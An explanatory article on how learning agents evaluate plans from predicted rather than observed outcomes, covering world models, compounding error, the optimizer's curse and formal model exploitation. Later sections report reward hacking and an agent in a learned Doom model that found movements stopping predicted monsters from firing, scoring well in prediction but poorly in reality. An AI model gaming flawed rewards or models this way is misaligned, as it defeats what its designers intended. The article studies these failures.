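# How learning agents evaluate plans whose outcomes are predicted rather than observed

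## Why plans are judged on predicted outcomes

A learning agent is a computer program that chooses actions and uses data to improve its choices. Many such agents plan by comparing several courses of action before they act and picking the one with the best score. The agent has not yet carried out any of these plans, so it scores each one on its predicted outcome. These predictions come from past data and from people's decisions about what to model and how.

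### Facts and values in a choice

Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, separates a factual input, what would happen if the agent took a given course, from an evaluative input, how good that would be. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* ties the factual input to probabilities, which represent the agent's beliefs, and the evaluative input to utilities, which represent its desires. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

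The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student who may or may not study for an exam:

EU(study) = P(pass if study) × U(study and pass) + P(fail if study) × U(study and fail)

Suppose a student values passing at 10 and the effort of studying at −2, and believes the chance of passing is 0.9 with studying and 0.5 without. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying has an expected value of 5. If the student instead values the effort at −5, the expected value of studying drops to 4, and the student should not study. The same happens if the effort stays at −2 but the student believes the chance of passing after studying is only 0.6. A change in what the student wants or believes can therefore reverse the decision, although only the beliefs can be false.

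Normative decision theory mostly leaves open where the 0.9 comes from. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, the theory asks how an agent's attitudes should fit together and sets aside which beliefs are reasonable in the situation at hand. An agent that has to act still needs a number, and it can't observe one. The student either studies or doesn't, so only one of the two choices ever produces a result, and that result is a single pass or fail rather than a probability. Earlier students' results help only if this student and this exam resemble the earlier ones. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this assumption of resemblance to David Hume's principle that the future will resemble the past, and points out that most machine learning relies on it.

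A chess program can try almost any plan, because the rules are the whole environment and the program can return to the same position any number of times. A traffic simulator can also be reset, but its results are still only predictions about real traffic.

### The vocabulary, on the approach to a red light

A car is travelling at 50 km/h and the traffic light 30 m ahead is red. The *state* is the agent's description of the situation at one moment, here the speed, the distance to the stop line and the colour of the light. An *action* is what the agent does in one step, such as applying a certain brake pressure over the next second. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that the agent considers before carrying it out, such as "brake moderately for four seconds" or "coast for one second, then brake hard for two". A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "brake moderately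 whenever a red light is within 30 m, otherwise hold the speed".

The *reward* is a number that measures how good one step is. Suppose the reward is −1 for a second of moderate braking, −5 for a second of hard braking, 0 for a second of coasting, and −100 for crossing the line on red. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole plan, so if both plans stop the car in time, moderate braking returns −4 and the late, hard stop returns −10. Later rewards often count for less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the usual formula, which multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the two returns become about −3.4 and −8.6, so moderate braking still has the higher return.

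So far we have assumed that the car would stop in time. The agent predicts this with a *world model*, a learned predictor of what follows from a state and an action. Course slides from McGill University (2026) define a model more loosely, as "anything the agent can use to predict how the environment will respond". For moderate braking, the car's model might predict a speed of 37 km/h and 18 m to the line after one second. The agent then feeds that predicted state and the next action back into the model to predict the following second, and so on. A *rollout* is a predicted future built step by step from the model's own predictions. Here it ends with the car standing a little over 2 m short of the line. (Rawat and others also use the word for a recorded sequence of real steps.) The *horizon* is how many steps ahead the agent predicts and scores, in this case four. Because a rollout depends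 on the model's transitions and has no direct access to the real ones, a point Chu and colleagues stress, it can be coherent and still wrong.

Researchers differ on how much a world model contains. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on planning agents often defines it narrowly, as a learned transition function coupled with a reward predictor, while other work uses the term for general-purpose simulators. Chu and colleagues leave the reward and the policy out of the world model. Separating prediction from reward is useful because different agents could then share a predictor. For example, an ambulance and a taxi could use the same predictor of how cars brake and differ only in how their stops are scored.

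Planning methods of this type assume that the state holds everything needed to predict the next state and reward, given the action. The state described above omits whether the road is wet, so two approaches to a junction that look identical to the agent can end differently, and rollouts won't reveal the cause. If the car has no sensor for a wet road, the agent has to infer wetness from past observations, such as how slowly the car lost speed at the last junction.

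### From prediction to action and back

In a colloquium talk, LeCun (2022) described an agent as a set of separate modules, including an actor, a world model and a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, and the actor adjusts the sequence until it can't lower the predicted cost further. LeCun likened this to *model predictive control*, an older engineering method distinguished by *replanning*, in which the agent carries out only the first part of the best plan, observes the result, and plans again from there.

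To stop the car, the agent proposes a few hundred braking sequences, predicts how each would play out, and adds up the predicted rewards. Four seconds of moderate braking scores best, so the agent applies the first second of that plan and then checks the car's state. The car is doing 41 km/h instead of the predicted 37, and about 17 m remain. At the rate it is actually slowing, it needs another 26 m to stop. The agent plans again from the observed state, and if it also corrects its estimate of the brakes, firmer braking now scores best.

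Replanning can correct prediction errors only after the agent has acted on them, and only if the situation still allows a correction. If a car coasts for one second too long, no new plan can stop it before the line. The agent has to choose that first step using predictions alone. Because it picks the highest-scoring plan out of hundreds, it tends to pick plans that the model wrongly predicts will do well, an effect known as *model exploitation*.

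### Agents without a world model

Some agents, called model-free, never predict a next state. Rawat warns against reading "model-free" as "assumption-free". Many of these agents still make predictions by learning a *value function*, which gives the total return the agent can expect from each state onward without predicting the intermediate steps.

Fresh experience corrects a value function through a rule called temporal-difference learning. After one step from state *s* to state *s′* with reward *r*, the agent updates its estimate V:

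new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the agent valued the approach at −4. It brakes for a second, earns −1, and arrives in a state that it values at −5 because earlier approaches at that speed and distance ended in hard braking. With γ = 0.9, the bracket is −1 − 4.5 + 4 = −1.5, and with α = 0.1, the new estimate is −4.15. Hundreds of such steps can move a poor estimate towards the returns the agent actually gets. But the correction includes another estimate, the −5, so until the agent has seen how approaches end, it is partly correcting one guess with another.

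The agent can update an action's value only from a step that took place. If the car's policy always brakes at 30 m, its records contain no case of coasting there, so no observation will ever contradict the value the agent assigns to coasting at that distance. A neural network will still output a value, based on situations it treats as similar. Rawat uses *coverage* to mean whether the data contain the actions a new policy would take. An agent can improve coverage by exploring, which means sometimes taking actions it does not currently rate best, but this is risky near a red light with other people around. The alternative is *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would have performed, but it also needs coverage.

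### Three braking tests

Suppose engineers measure a car's braking distance as 0.5 m from 10 km/h, 2 m from 20 km/h and 4.5 m from 30 km/h. A planner wants to know the braking distance from 100 km/h. The table compares three formulas with the measurements, where speed *v* is in km/h and distances are in metres.

| Speed | Measured | Straight line: 0.2v − 1.67 | Square law: 0.005v² | Square law plus a small extra term |
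|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 km/h | 2.0 | 2.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30 km/h | 4.5 | 4.33 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 km/h | none | 18 | 50 | 100 |

The straight line fits every measurement to within about 0.35 m, an error an engineer could easily attribute to imprecise measurement. But at 100 km/h it predicts a braking distance of 18 m, while the square law predicts 50 m, so a planner that uses the line will brake about 30 m too late.

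An exact fit to the measurements isn't enough to determine the formula, as the last column shows. Its extra term, 0.000001 × v(v − 10)(v − 20)(v − 30), is zero at every measured speed and never exceeds one centimetre between 0 and 30 km/h, but it adds 50 m at 100 km/h. Infinitely many curves pass through the three points, and their predictions for 100 km/h can differ by any amount.

The reason to prefer the square law comes from prior knowledge of physics rather than from the table. A constant braking force removes the same amount of energy from the car in every metre, and the car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. This is a good reason, but it holds only while the force is constant.

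Such decisions are *modelling choices*, which people make before learning starts. They include the state description, the type of model, the time step, the horizon and the reward. Every learning method requires them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely stated, the theorem is that if any function could have produced the data, no learning algorithm beats any other on average. A method that extrapolates well does so because its *inductive bias*, the functions it tends to pick when several fit the data, matches the world.

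Neural networks have such tendencies even when nobody chose them. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Outside the range of the training data, the networks' predictions almost at once became straight lines along any direction away from the origin. When the team fitted lines to those predictions, R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) always exceeded 0.99. Their proof covers two-layer networks under idealised training, and they found the same pattern in experiments with other depths and widths. These networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, and the braking law is quadratic. A network that matched the square law perfectly up to 30 km/h and then kept the slope it had there would predict 25.5 m at 100 km/h, about half the distance the square law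 gives.

Networks built from different units extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network whose units square their input did well on quadratics, but a four-layer one did not. Theory is less useful for predicting how networks of the smoother units now in common use will extrapolate. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the output of a network of GELUs, which are one such unit, grew without limit on both sides, although a GELU itself flattens out on one side and one would expect the network to do the same.

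An agent can also choose a poor plan even when its model predicts accurately on data like its training data. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits, and it accurately predicted orbits in solar systems it had not seen. But when they trained it further to output the force on each planet, the forces implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the slice of data they used. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of this failure to modelling choices. The original set-up had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were next to each other, and it learned this badly. The amount of history also mattered. With a long history, the network fitted ellipses and continued them, while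 with only the last few positions it came to represent forces. Either method can forecast the path of an undisturbed planet, but planning a spacecraft's route requires predicting what happens when it fires its engine, and continuing an ellipse cannot do that.

The gap between 30 and 100 km/h is an instance of *distribution shift*, the difference between the situations in the training data and those that a plan would lead to. Shift can involve more than speed or distance. Xu and colleagues found that their networks could fail even on straight-line relationships if one input had stayed constant throughout training, as wetness does in three tests on a dry road. Planning itself also causes shift, because a plan that improves on past practice will usually take the agent into states that past practice did not reach.

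### Randomness and ignorance

If the engineers repeat the stop from 30 km/h, they might measure 4.3 m, then 4.6 m, then 4.5 m. This scatter and the doubt about 100 km/h are both uncertainty, but they call for different responses. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference with two questions. Will a coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word *kichwa* mean head or tail? Someone may give even odds on both, but could look up the word in a dictionary and has no similar way to settle the toss. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's, or the agent's, lack of knowledge. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data. With a thousand stops from 30 km/h, the engineers could measure the scatter precisely, but they would not reduce it.

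An agent that can put off a decision or collect data first should distinguish uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance, because collecting data helps only with ignorance. If the agent must decide now, it can average over everything it is unsure about, and the source of the uncertainty doesn't affect the result. Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute this argument for ignoring the distinction to Bayesians and accept it for forced choices.

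They also divide ignorance into two kinds. *Approximation uncertainty* is doubt about which member of a chosen family of models is best, such as which slope the straight line should have. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about the family itself. More stops from 10 to 30 km/h would determine the slope to several decimal places, and an agent that considers only straight lines would become steadily more confident in its prediction of 18 m. Careful engineers would catch this mistake because the line keeps missing the 20 km/h stops by a third of a metre, but they would have little hope of catching the one-centimetre term.

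Whether variation in outcomes counts as randomness or ignorance depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state omits whether the road is wet, the effect of rain looks like chance. Adding that information allows the model to learn part of the variation.

More data reduces ignorance only if it comes from the right place. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. At one location, every observation is a fair coin flip. At another, every observation equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, fixed in advance. A learner that collects data only at the coin-flip location knows nothing about the bit after a million observations, while a single observation at the other location reveals it. Engineers have the same problem if they want to know whether brakes fade above 80 km/h but never test them above 30. Young also analyzes cases where some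 of the data comes from the informative location but is noisy. If that share is small, the total number of observations needed grows in inverse proportion to it, so when only one stop in a thousand is fast, the engineers learn almost nothing about fading from a few hundred stops.

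## How a small prediction error can reverse the choice between plans

Prediction errors can make a planner choose a worse plan when they change how the plans rank. A small error about a single step can do this if the plans are long enough. Many errors leave the choice unchanged. For example, if the model overrates every plan by the same amount, the best plan still gets the highest score.

### A safe plan and a risky plan

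An agent is choosing between two plans. The safe plan gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The risky plan gives 0.6 per step, but after each reward it may end permanently and give no further reward. The true probability of ending is 0.05 per step, but the agent's model predicts 0.01.

The risky plan makes its payment at step *t* only if it has survived *t* − 1 chances of ending. If *p* is the chance of ending, the expected payments over H steps add up to

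expected return = 0.6 × (1 − (1 − p)^H) / p

| Steps | Safe plan | Risky plan, predicted | Risky plan, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.94 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.74 | 4.82 |
| 20 | 10 | 10.93 | 7.70 |
| 40 | 20 | 19.86 | 10.46 |

Over five steps the risky plan is better, and the agent picks it. Over ten steps the agent still picks it, although the safe plan would earn 0.18 more on average. The safe plan becomes better at 9 steps, but the agent's model doesn't rank it higher until 39, so the agent chooses wrongly at every length in between. At 40 steps it chooses correctly again, even though its model overestimates the risky plan's reward by more than 9. The size of a prediction error therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether the decision is wrong.

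An agent could end up with such a model by chance. Suppose it estimates the chance of ending by counting the endings in records of 100 risky steps. The records will contain five endings on average, but about 4% of the time they will contain one or none.

### How one-step errors add up

The standard result on this question is the *simulation lemma*, which goes back to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. It limits how far a policy's predicted return can be from its real return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in any predicted reward. Let ε_T be the largest error in the next-state probabilities, added up over all possible next states. In the example ε_T is 0.08, because the model puts 0.04 too much probability on continuing and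 0.04 too little on ending. Then, for every policy and every starting state,

|predicted return − real return| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

The weights 1, γ, γ², … sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. When γ = 0.9, an endless stream of equal rewards has the same total value as ten of those rewards without discounting.

A reward error adds the same amount at each step, so its total grows in proportion to the horizon. The total from a transition error grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because a wrong transition at one step affects the rewards at all later steps. In the example, doubling the horizon from five steps to ten roughly quadruples the error in the risky plan's score, from 0.23 to 0.92.

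This growth has to level off eventually, since a model can't misplace more than all of the probability. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proof ignores this and adds a fresh error of ε_T at every step. They instead track the *overlap*, the share of probability that the model and reality place on the same states. The overlap starts at 1, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it. In the example at least 0.96 remains after one step and 0.66 after ten, but after a hundred steps the guarantee is below 0.02. In the worst case, the probability outside the overlap earns the full reward in reality and nothing in the model, or the reverse. This gives

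|predicted return − real return| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With γ = 0.99, ε_T = 0.08 and perfectly predicted rewards, the original lemma limits the error to 396, although no return can exceed 100. The new limit is about 80.

Lobel and Parr also show that no tighter limit holds without further assumptions. Their proof uses a state that actually gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the model predicts a chance of ε_T/2 at each step of moving to a state that gives no reward from then on. The risky plan has nearly the same structure, so its error is close to the maximum. Over ten steps, with rewards of at most 0.6, the largest possible error is 0.97, and the plan's actual error is 0.92.

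The lemma limits the gap between the predicted and real returns of a single policy. An agent that picks the policy with the highest predicted return can earn less than the best policy would by up to twice that limit, because the model may underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate the chosen one's.

The lemma is hard to apply to a learned model because ε_T has to hold in every state, and a test on recorded data covers only recorded states. In the earlier example, the model predicted that the car would slow from 50 to 37 km/h in one second, but the car was still doing 41. If the model makes the same mistake every second, its predicted position is wrong by about half a metre after one second and by 5 m after three. By then the rollout may also have reached combinations of speed and distance that never occurred in the data, where the model's next prediction could be much worse.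 Researchers call this build-up *compounding error*.

### Planning less far ahead when data are scarce

If errors grow with the horizon, an agent with a poor model might do better by planning less far ahead. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by separating two discount factors. The problem's discount factor, γ_eval, determines how good a policy really is. The agent plans with a second factor, γ, which it may set lower than γ_eval.

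Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and estimates the next-state probabilities from *n* samples of every action in every state. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 95%, its loss compared with the best policy is no more than

(γ_eval − γ)R / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √(ln(40 × S × A × N) / 2n)

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning discount γ under some set of transition probabilities. The left-hand term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it vanishes when γ reaches γ_eval. The right-hand term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulate, so the best γ is usually an intermediate value that rises with the amount of data.

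Part of the right-hand term's growth comes from N. An agent with γ = 0 takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so barring ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts. With ten states, two actions and a γ close enough to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal. The more policies an agent can choose from, the more likely it is to find one that fits chance patterns in its data. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a flexible curve fits the noise in the measurements.

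A test of the theory used 1,000 randomly generated problems with ten states, two actions and γ_eval = 0.99. The agents learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 recorded runs of ten random steps each. Averaged over the problems, the best planning discount was between 0.4 and 0.65 for all four amounts of data, and it rose as the amount of data increased. Discounts in this range give an effective horizon of two or three steps, while the problems themselves have an effective horizon of 100 steps. Choosing the planning discount by cross-validation, which plans on one part of the data and scores the result on the rest, came close to the best fixed value for every amount of data.

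Limited computation had a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues also tested a search method that samples possible futures from an accurate simulator. An intermediate search depth always performed best, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of samples from 5,000 to 100,000.

In their random problems, an agent that looks only two steps ahead misses little, because rewards arrive at every step and each action can lead to half of the states. In the safe-or-risky problem, a shorter horizon doesn't help. An agent that will carry out its plan for ten steps but scores only the first five still picks the risky plan and still loses 0.18. It would need both a better model and the full horizon to see that the safe plan is better.

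Planning with learned neural models also works best at intermediate horizons. *HaM-World* (2026) reports that the best planning horizon on four simulated control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, return on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the method's usual horizon of 6 steps. A model may also be reliable in some states and poor in others, so *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) proposes a separate horizon for each state, based on how much error the model accumulates around that state.

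### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

An agent that compares hundreds of plans will also tend to overrate the one with the highest score. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this problem for human decision analysts. It arises even if each plan's score is right on average, because a plan is more likely to rank first when its score is too high.

Suppose ten plans are equally good and the agent scores each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, the highest score overstates its plan's value by about 1.54. The average overstatement is 0.85 with three plans and zero with one.

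*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that, on average, an agent doesn't underrate the plan it chooses. If C is the chosen plan and B is the truly best plan, then C's score is at least as high as B's, because the agent chose C, and C's true value is at most B's, because B is the best. The error in C's score (the score minus the true value) is therefore at least as large as the error in B's. The error in B's score averages zero, so the error in C's score averages zero or more.

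The curse makes an error like the one in the safe-or-risky problem much more likely. For a single risky plan with 100 recorded steps, the chance of seeing at most one ending was about 4%. If the agent has ten such plans, each with its own records, the chance that at least one looks this safe is 31%, and the agent will tend to pick that plan.

When all the plans are equally good, the chosen plan tends to do worse than predicted, but the agent loses nothing by choosing it. When the plans differ in value, the agent can also pick the wrong one. With three plans truly worth −1, 0 and 1 and the same errors as before, it picks the best plan 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. The 2006 paper printed 0.22 for this case. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces that figure to a fault in the simulation and shows that the average overestimate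 shrinks more slowly than first reported as the plans' true values move apart.

These figures assume independent errors, but plans scored by one world model usually share some errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several ways to develop an oil field, all scored with the same estimate of how much oil is there. An overestimate may raise every score without changing the order. Errors that rise and fall together therefore reduce the disappointment. For the same reason, a hundred braking sequences that differ by a tenth of a second don't provide a hundred independent chances of a lucky error. But a shared error can also favour one group of plans over the rest. If the model overrates coasting, it gives every coasting plan too high a score, and comparing those plans with one another won't reveal the mistake.

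Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as noisy evidence and combining it with what the agent expected before it scored the plan. Suppose plans of this type are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. One plan scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 2, and another scores 1 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. Bayes' rule reduces the scores to 0.4 and 0.8, so the second plan ranks higher. If the prior expectations are correct, ranking plans by these adjusted scores removes the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim objects that those expectations are often unknown.

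### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

Researchers had used "model exploitation" informally for years, for example after Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned version of the video game *Doom* in 2018. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives it a formal definition based on order. Take two transition models T and T′, one of which can be reality, and let J be a policy's expected return. For a given reward, discount and set of policies, the two models are *exploitable* if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

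J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

The safe and risky plans are such a pair over ten steps, but not over five. Under this definition, a model with very small errors may be harmful, even though a model that overrates every policy by 1,000 is harmless.

The paper's main theorem concerns policies that choose actions at random with given probabilities, such as braking with probability 0.7 at 30 m from the line and 0.4 at 20 m. A set of these policies contains an *open subset* if it includes some policy and every policy reachable by slightly changing its probabilities, in any combination. The set of all such policies contains an open subset, but a list of two fixed plans does not. On any set that contains one, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

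A small calculation shows why exceptions are so rare. Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities, and the real return increases at a rate of 3 as the first rises and 2 as the second rises. The model estimates these rates as 3 and 2.1, so it is nearly right, and it correctly predicts that raising either probability helps. If the first probability is raised by 0.0068 and the second is lowered by 0.01, the real return changes by 0.0204 − 0.02 = +0.0004, but the predicted return changes by 0.0204 − 0.021 = −0.0006. The new policy is therefore better than the old one, but the model ranks it as worse.

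Such a trade exists wherever the ratio between the two rates differs, even slightly. If the rates have the same ratio and direction throughout the open subset, the proof shows that the two models rank every policy alike, even if their predictions differ. Work on *value equivalence* also builds on the idea that different models can be equally useful for planning.

The theorem still holds if the set includes only policies within some small distance of the best possible return, so an agent can't rule out reversals by considering only good policies. But these reversals do little harm, because if two policies are both within 0.01 of the best return, choosing the worse one lowers the return by at most 0.01.

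The theorem also doesn't show that a planner will pick the wrong policy from a reversed pair. A planner carries out only the policy with the highest score, and both policies in the reversed pair may score poorly.

### Model exploitation and reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues had used the same kind of definition in 2022 for *reward hacking*, where an agent does well on a flawed reward function and badly on the intended one. In their definition, two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders in a fixed environment, whereas in model exploitation the reward is fixed and the predicted consequences of actions differ. They also proved that reversals are unavoidable on policy sets containing an open subset. Their proof does not carry over to transition models, because a policy's return is linear in the rewards (doubling every reward doubles the return) but not in the transition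 probabilities, as the powers of 1 − *p* in the risky plan's return show.

Any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by constructing a suitable second reward function, but the reverse is not always possible. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and nothing for pressing the right one. Swapping the rewards reverses the ranking of "always press left" and "always press right". No error in predicting what the buttons do to the world could reverse it, because the reward depends only on which button the agent presses.

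The comparison between reward functions and transition models is less clear for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, apart from degenerate cases, there is always a different, non-trivial reward function that never reverses the original's ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no such guarantee for transition models and concludes that exploitation persists on finite sets.

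The paper's counterexample supports only a limited conclusion, because no transition model could mislead the agent in this task. One of its three policies earns 1 at every step in every state, another earns nothing, and the third earns something in between. Every possible transition model ranks these policies in the same order, so no safe model can rank them differently. The paper leaves open which finite sets of policies are safe, which matters because many planners choose from a finite list of candidates.

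### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Since tiny reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance ε. A reversal now counts only if the two policies differ by more than ε in both models, in opposite directions. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces for any state and action, which is half of ε_T and equals 0.04 in the safe-or-risky problem. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

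H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

| Model error δ | Safe horizon with tolerance 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 6 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | about 33 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

When errors are small, the safe horizon is roughly √(ε/δ), so planning ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. If one policy's predicted return is more than ε above another's, but its true return is more than ε below, the errors in the two returns add up to more than 2ε, so at least one return is wrong by more than ε. The safe horizon is the longest horizon at which the lemma rules out an error that large. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, the largest possible error is 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

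A particular problem can be much safer than the worst case, which is what the guarantee covers. In the safe-or-risky problem with endless plans and discounted rewards, the rewards go up to only 0.6, so a tolerance of 1 in the table corresponds to 0.6 here, and the guarantee ends at an effective horizon of 6. The two rankings disagree for effective horizons between 5 and 21, but the risky plan's predicted advantage is at most 0.51 at every horizon, so a reversal larger than 0.6 never happens.

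Even with a tolerance of 1, the agent can lose more than 1. Suppose two policies each earn 1 per step, the good one never ends, and the bad one ends with probability 0.02 per step. A model that gives both a 0.01 probability of ending per step has an error of δ = 0.01 and scores them equally. At the safe horizon of 11, their true values are 11 for the good policy and 9.17 for the bad one. An agent that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 1.83, though this doesn't count as a reversal because the model scored the policies equally. Lobel and Parr's doubled limit caps the loss at 2.

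Using the formula for a real learned model would require knowing δ, the error in the worst state, which tests on recorded data can't establish. δ also ignores how far a prediction is from the actual outcome. If a car will certainly be doing 41 km/h and the model predicts 40 with certainty, the predicted and actual distributions don't overlap, so δ is 1, just as if the model had predicted 200. The safe horizon with tolerance 1 is then only 2 steps. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, while a car's speed and position vary continuously.

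A model's average one-step error is easy to measure, but the model with the lowest error may not be the best for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of a world model called LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, a simulated navigation task. The version with the lowest one-step error was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals. One suggested explanation is that sharper predictions led the planner to commit to near-maximal actions, which its score did not penalise until the end of the horizon. The versions also differed in how much history they used, and a comparison of only three can't separate the effect of history from the effect of accuracy.

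## Agents trained inside learned video games

In a video game, researchers can easily check a predicted score against a real one. They train a policy on a model's predictions, run it in the actual game a hundred times, and compare the averages. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this in *World Models* with Take Cover, a scenario from the shooter *Doom*. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can step left, step right or stand still. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

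### A predicted version of Doom

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random, and trained two networks on the recordings. The first compresses each frame into 64 numbers. The second is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It takes the current 64 numbers, the action and its memory, and predicts the 64 numbers for the next frame and the probability that the player will be dead by then. If that probability exceeds 50%, the predicted game ends.

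The policy, a small controller, then trained in predicted games instead of the real one. It had 1,088 weights, one for each of the 64 numbers describing the frame and the 1,024 numbers in the predictor's memory. It multiplied each number by its weight, added the results, and moved left, moved right or stayed put depending on the total. An evolutionary search set the weights. In each generation it tried 64 controllers, played 16 predicted games with each, and used the average survival times to choose the next 64. The real game supplied only the recordings and the final tests.

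The compressor learned to reproduce images, whether or not the details mattered to the agent. It kept the brick pattern on the walls of the Doom room but could get the number of monsters wrong. In a car-racing game from the same paper, it left out road tiles, although the agent earns its reward by driving over them.

### Monsters that never fired

In early experiments, the controller found tricks that do not exist in the real game. In some games, it moved in a way that stopped the predicted monsters from firing at all. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements made it vanish.

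Ha and Schmidhuber blamed distribution shift. Their controller also had the unusual ability to read the predictor's whole memory, like a player who can see the game engine's internal variables. The search could therefore find movements that pushed this memory towards values for which the predictor generated no fireballs.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that found surprising solutions, including some that exploited a badly specified reward or broke the intended limits of their training environment. In Doom, the agent exploited a flaw in the learned model.

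### Adding randomness

For each of the 64 numbers that describe the next frame, the predictor outputs a mixture of five bell curves, and the program draws a value from that mixture. One curve might correspond to a monster standing idle and another to the same monster firing. A setting called *temperature*, written τ, controls how random the draws are. The program raises each curve's weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the weights to sum to 1. A higher τ also widens the curves. Setting τ to 1 leaves the predictions as the network learned them.

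Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them in 100 real games per temperature. The ± figures show how much results varied between games.

| Temperature | Predicted score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | none | 210 ± 108 |
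| Best score on the public leaderboard | none | 820 ± 58 |

A made-up example shows why low temperatures failed. Suppose the predicted chance that a monster fires is 0.01 at every step when τ = 1, which gives about 21 shots in a full-length game. At τ = 0.5, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000, or roughly one shot every five games, and at τ = 0.1 it is practically zero. Raising τ to 1.15 increases the chance to 0.018, or about 38 shots per game, and raising it to 1.30 increases the chance to 0.028, or about 60.

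In the actual experiment, the monsters at τ = 0.10 failed to fire whatever the controller did. Almost any controller survived to the end, so good and bad controllers received nearly the same predicted score. This did not formally reverse their ranking, but the search had no basis for selecting better ones. The resulting controller averaged 193 in the real game, slightly below random play, though a gap that small could be chance.

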